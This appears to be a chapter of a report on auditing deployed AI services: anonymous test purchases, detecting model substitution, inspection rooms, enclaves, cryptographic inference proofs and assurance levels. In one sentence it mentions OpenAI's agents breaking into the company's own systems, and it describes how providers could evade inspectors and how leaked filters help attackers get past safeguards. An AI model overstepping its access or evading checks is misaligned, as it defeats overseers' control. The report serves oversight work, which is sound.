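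A provider may recognise an inspector who uses a false name by the payment card, the network address or the questions themselves. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could store well-known test questions, answer those with the genuine model and give everybody else a cheaper one. Lu and colleagues measured how easily a provider might spot their own test tasks. Given ten leaked tests, a simple program that matched letter patterns recognised at least 99.6 per cent of the invented tasks, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. When the tasks came from real problems in software projects, it recognised at most 1.1 per cent, about as many as by chance.

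The inspector of the benefits chatbot could therefore take real questions from the contractor's log, change the personal details, and send the questions over several days from different accounts. Using the legal power to make a company switch off its logging would not help, because it would reveal the inspector.

API-TAIL needs the complete input to the model, but an anonymous customer sees only the question and the answer. An inspector posing as an anonymous customer can save both, then reveal the inspection and demand the log entries for those conversations. The entries should contain the system prompt and the retrieved pages, which the inspector can put into the reference copy along with the answer. If the contractor has altered an answer in the log, it will not match the inspector's record.

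An agent is harder to buy anonymously because it acts on the world. Testing a travel agent may mean booking real flights and cancelling them. To find out how the benefits chatbot reads claimants' files, the inspector would need a claimant with a file. The city could create a fictional claimant without telling the contractor, but the city would know about the test. CertClaim avoids some of these difficulties by having the auditor supply the scaffold and a safe copy of a software project. It therefore checks the model behind the service and could miss a fault in the company's own scaffold.

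Agents also give a dishonest provider more opportunities to switch models, since one task may involve dozens of calls. Lu and colleagues simulated providers that sent roughly a quarter of sessions or calls to a substitute. Testing with one batch of tasks detected between 71 and 100 per cent of these providers, depending on the model, and testing with four batches detected between 87 and 100 per cent.

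On a personalised service, an inspector's new account is unusual because it has no history. The inspector can build up a history over several weeks, but the account will still resemble those of only some customers. A company may also try a new version on a small share of accounts. If 2 per cent of accounts have it, the 3/p rule calls for about 150 randomly assigned accounts to be likely to find it, and asking 10,000 questions from a single account would not replace them. Customers could volunteer to ask the same question from their own accounts, which would include long histories that an inspector cannot imitate. They would have to agree to share the answers, and the people willing to do that may not be typical.

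## Where the sample is examined and who holds it

Buying a sample anonymously does not put a company's secrets at risk, but keeping a reference copy for an inspector to compare it with does. Whoever holds that copy can lose it, leak it or tamper with it. Companies and inspectors therefore argue almost as much about where to examine a sample as about what it should contain.

### What leaks with each part

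| Part | What a leak allows | Can the holder undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with enough chips can run the model for ever, without its filters | No |
| System prompt | Attackers can look for gaps in the rules | Mostly, by rewriting it |
| Filters | Attackers can try out wordings in private | Partly, by retraining them |
| Scaffold | Attackers learn which tools the system can call, and how | Partly, by changing the code and passwords |
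| Retrieval corpus | Strangers can read copyrighted or personal documents | No |
| Logs | Strangers can read users' conversations | No |

The size of the weights gives them some protection against copying. Copying the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model takes about four and a half hours over a connection that carries a gigabit a second, but about six months at a megabit a second. The slower connection is enough for an inspection room, because test scores are small. It would not protect a system prompt, which is short enough to fit in an email.

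Access can reveal secrets even if no file leaves the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An inspector may need the full set of probabilities to test whether the public service matches the sample, but a competitor would also want that data. Someone who can also fine-tune the model and study its filters may learn how to get past them.

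Leaks from corpora and logs mostly harm people who have no say in where a sample is examined or who holds it. The city's web pages are public, but another operator's corpus may contain licensed books or staff records, and the claimant's log entry may mention her illness. A company's preferences are a poor guide to what needs protecting, because it will worry most about its weights.

### Five arrangements

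The regulator can take a copy of the sample, or its inspectors can examine it in a room at the company or through an API with deeper access than customers get. They can also use a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. Or the company can keep the model private and supply a *cryptographic proof*, a file that lets the inspector check a calculation without repeating it.

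| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the inspector can test | Who could interfere | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Regulator and company | Everything, as often as necessary | The company, by supplying the wrong copy | Chips and a secure building |
| Room | Company | Whatever the company's machines and rules permit | The company, which runs the machines | Travel, and staff time on both sides |
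| API | Company | Whatever the interface permits, possibly including activations and fine-tuning | The company, which can watch the tests or change the model | Building the interface |
| Enclave | Company, in encrypted form | Tests that both sides approved beforehand | The chip maker, or anyone who can open the machine | Setting it up, and somewhat slower tests |
| Proof | Company | Whether particular weights produced a particular reply | Someone who finds a flaw in the proof system | Roughly 40 to 100 times the normal computing |

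#### A copy, a room or an API

Having a copy of the model suits the inspector best, because the company can't see the tests and the inspector can repeat them years later. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that regulators already run their own test sites for food, medical devices and car emissions. The chips are affordable if the regulator rents them only for the tests. Security is the harder problem, because a regulator that held models from five companies would be a more attractive target than any one of those companies.

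When inspectors examine an AI system in a room at the company, the weights stay where they are. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, including escorts, background checks, accounts that expire automatically and a ban on wireless connections for outsiders' devices. Companies considering a merger also use "clean teams", people who may read the other side's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Inspectors have to arrange another visit if they later think of another test. They may also depend on the company to choose the material, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did.

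An API is cheaper and lets the inspector work from the office, even for tests that need access to activations or fine-tuning. But the inspector has to trust that the API is serving the right model and that the model doesn't change during the inspection.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend an audit trail of everything the evaluators open or run. This would help the company trace a leak, but it would also show the company what the inspector suspects. A neutral third party could keep the trail sealed unless a leak occurs.

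### The training-data rooms in the copyright cases

Parties to American copyright lawsuits have already tried both a physical inspection room and a remote one. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it agreed on an inspection procedure. The authors' representatives could examine training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones and cameras outside.

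The New York Times and the Daily News searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that OpenAI had set up. The publishers' lawyers wrote in a letter to the court on 20 November 2024 that they and their experts had spent over 150 hours searching since the start of the month. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines.

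OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure or the original file names. The publishers said that without these they could not use the recovered files to show where their articles had been used to build the models, and had to redo a week's work. They also said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

OpenAI gave the court a different account two days later. It said the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration that removed the folders and some file names from a drive meant only for temporary storage. OpenAI saw no reason to believe that any files were lost.

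Both sides agree that the folders and names went missing, but they disagree about who was to blame and how much it mattered. A search result is weak evidence if nobody can tell which data set it came from. The publishers could have kept their own backup if the rules had let them take results away each evening. Before starting work, an inspector should settle whether results can be taken away. The results can be small enough for the company to check that they contain none of its data.

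The publishers concluded that OpenAI was best placed to search its own data. That would have saved them time but given OpenAI even more control over the evidence.

### How an enclave works

An enclave lets two parties who distrust each other run a test together. The company does not see the questions, and the inspector does not see the weights. *Remote attestation* is the procedure by which each of them checks, from a distance, what the enclave is running. The details vary between chips, but the main steps are these:

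1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate that lets others check the chip's signatures.
2. The company loads the test program into the enclave. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and calculates hashes of the program and of the chip's own built-in software.
3. The inspector sends a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and a public encryption key whose secret half exists only inside the enclave. The random number rules out an old report.
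5. The inspector checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the hashes against those of the program both sides approved.
6. The inspector uses the enclave's public key to encrypt the test questions. The company makes the same checks, then sends the enclave the key that unlocks the weights.
7. The program runs the tests and releases only the agreed results.

If the weights are on a separate GPU, that chip needs a report too.

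A matching hash shows that the approved program is running, but not that the program is free of faults, so someone on each side has to read it first. If a fault makes the program print activations along with the scores, the enclave will release the activations too.

The report also covers only the machine that produced it. The company could run the genuine weights in the enclave and serve a cheaper model to the public. To rule this out, the public service would have to run in enclaves as well, and its reports would have to include a hash of the weights.

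Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, this means trusting the maker's master keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to *side channels*, which are clues such as timing or power use that reveal what a chip is calculating. Attestation also limits the inspection to particular chips. Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

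The most awkward problem for an inspection is that the company usually owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from Intel processors with less than $1,000 of equipment, and could then use such a key to forge the report in step 4. An inspector who relies on an enclave should therefore control the room it is in, or at least seal the machine.

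Speed is a smaller obstacle. According to measurements that Song cites, an enclave on Nvidia's H100 chip reduced output by 2.9 per cent when 64 requests ran together and by 15.4 per cent when one ran alone. But there is little practical experience of such inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used H100 enclaves for tests that protected both sides, so far only on small systems that the public does not use.

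### What a cryptographic proof shows

To use a proof, the company first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then prove that those weights produced a particular reply to a particular input. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the inspector learns nothing about the weights except that this claim is true.

It may seem odd that anyone can check a calculation without redoing it, but there is a simple example. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Working out the product in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The inspector can instead choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and check whether

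A(Br) = Cr

This takes only three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided the company committed to C before it knew r. Modern proof systems combine more elaborate random checks of this kind, and zero-knowledge systems also hide the matrices.

A proof does not show that the committed weights are the ones an inspector tested, or that they are safe. Song cites an attack in which a nominally large model's weights require hardly any real computation. The inspector therefore needs one session with the actual weights file, in a room or an enclave, to test the model and confirm that the commitment matches it. After that, proofs can link the public service to the tested model without another visit.

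#### FlashProve and its rivals

In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from several other institutions released FlashProve, a prototype that produces zero-knowledge proofs for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect when a routing service substitutes another model or an attacker alters the replies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that regulators could also use it to check that a company's chips are serving approved models.

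*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, reports that FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default. The proof shows that this token was the model's top choice after the preceding text. If the benefits chatbot gives "two" a probability of 0.3 and draws it when another word was more likely, the default proof cannot cover that word. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply by a looser standard, but it does not check random sampling or whether someone cut the reply short.

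Sable covers the whole reply, including sampling from a fixed seed and the point where the reply stops, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is currently meant for open-weight models.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while ordinary services use rounded fractions. The whole-number version sometimes picks a different token. For one Qwen model, Sable's version had the same top choice as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. But for two newer models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests, so many of the differences may be harmless.

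Solberg proposes that the company serve the whole-number version to the public. Song objects that companies don't do this, so an honest company could be unable to prove that a reply is genuine. FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, leaves the public service unchanged and checks a random selection of its calculations, allowing for rounding. It also covers the hidden system prompt, which would be useful to an inspector of the city's chatbot. In a small test, it accepted the honest reply and rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, including one with an altered prompt.

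FlashProve-Next achieves this by allowing a large tolerance. With its default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation for every reply without being caught. Lowering the limit to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of a reply's calculations, so they would exceed even the default limit.

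The software may also fail to match the mathematics behind it. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's security but does not guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally checked. That should worry the company more than the inspector, because a fault there could leak the weights, whereas a sound checking program would still reject a false proof.

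#### What proofs cost

In 2025, proofs looked impractically slow. Karvonen and colleagues cited one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove each pass through it. At those rates, a 2,000-token reply would have taken 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving.

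That estimate was too pessimistic even at the time. A company needs to commit to its weights only once if they don't change, and it can prove a finished reply in a single pass instead of one pass per token. Solberg's comparison, which accounts for the number of tokens, implies that zkLLM needed less than a second per token.

The 2026 systems are much faster:

- FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Its test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.
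- Sable proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents.
- FlashProve-Next takes 450 seconds of GPU time for one reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing it takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. A service running on 1,000 GPUs would need another 72,000 to prove every reply, but only 72 to prove one in a thousand.

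An inspector can check a random sample of replies. If a company secretly uses a substitute model for a tenth of its replies, the 3/p rule gives a sample of 30 a 95 per cent chance of including at least one reply from the substitute. FlashProve would take about five minutes on one chip to produce proofs for 30 requests of 1,024 tokens. The inspector should choose the replies after the company has sent them, and each proof must check enough of the reply to expose a substitute. A proof of one token may not be enough, because a cheaper model will often choose the same token.

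*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that gives weaker evidence. The company commits to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation and then reveals a few of them for checking. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a pass through the same 7-billion-parameter model. But each check also reveals some of the weights, which a company with a closed model may not accept.

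### Who should control the examination

Developers have a strong argument against giving regulators the weights. EU officials have a legal duty of confidentiality, and a court can punish a leak, but neither can undo one. Governments have lost very sensitive material before. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2017, hackers published tools that the National Security Agency had developed, and the WannaCry attack soon used one of them to disable computers around the world.

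Trade secrets can also leak without being stolen. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, but they think leaks are unlikely and that companies can manage the risk with ordinary safeguards.

Companies have security failures too, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems in July 2026. The theft argument also does not apply to weights that anyone can download, and it is weak for a prompt the company can rewrite.

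The auditors argue that a company controls the evidence when it controls the place where its system is examined. The company can decide which model version the inspectors see, what tools they may use and when they must leave. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The publishers' lost folders show that a company can also damage an investigation unintentionally.

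*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends test environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the tests. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records.

Much of this dispute would disappear if the company kept the weights on its premises but the inspector controlled the machine that runs them. The inspector would choose the file by its hash, install the test programs, seal the machine between visits and take away the results. The company would control the building and limit how much data could leave it. European inspectors already do something similar when they leave a large machine under seal at a customer's site. The company might still tamper with the machine, but it would have to break a seal.

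### Four levels of assurance

The access an inspector needs also depends on how much deception the inspection has to rule out. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (January 2026), proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves, unlike Charnock's three levels, which describe access to a model. The paper sorts what a company can open to auditors into four areas (model, system, governance and operations), and each assurance level adds to the access given at the level below.

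| Level | Access to the company's systems | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost | Expected to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, token scores, filters on or off | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, all safeguards removable | Sophisticated fraud, or faults in parts nobody sampled | $1 million or more | First half of 2026 |
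| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Also tamper-evident logs, deployment settings and unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The higher levels also cover staff interviews and internal decisions, because auditors can learn little about what a company runs privately from a harmless public model. At AAL-2, auditors check statistically that the model they tested is the one the public gets. At AAL-4, they use hardware attestation and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

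These levels are meant for companies whose models could cause very serious harm. Even the cheapest would be excessive for one complaint about a city's chatbot. For that complaint, the inspector could copy the old prompt, the old web page and, with the claimant's consent, her conversation. The model company could keep its weights and let the inspector run the recorded version through an API, with and without the old page.
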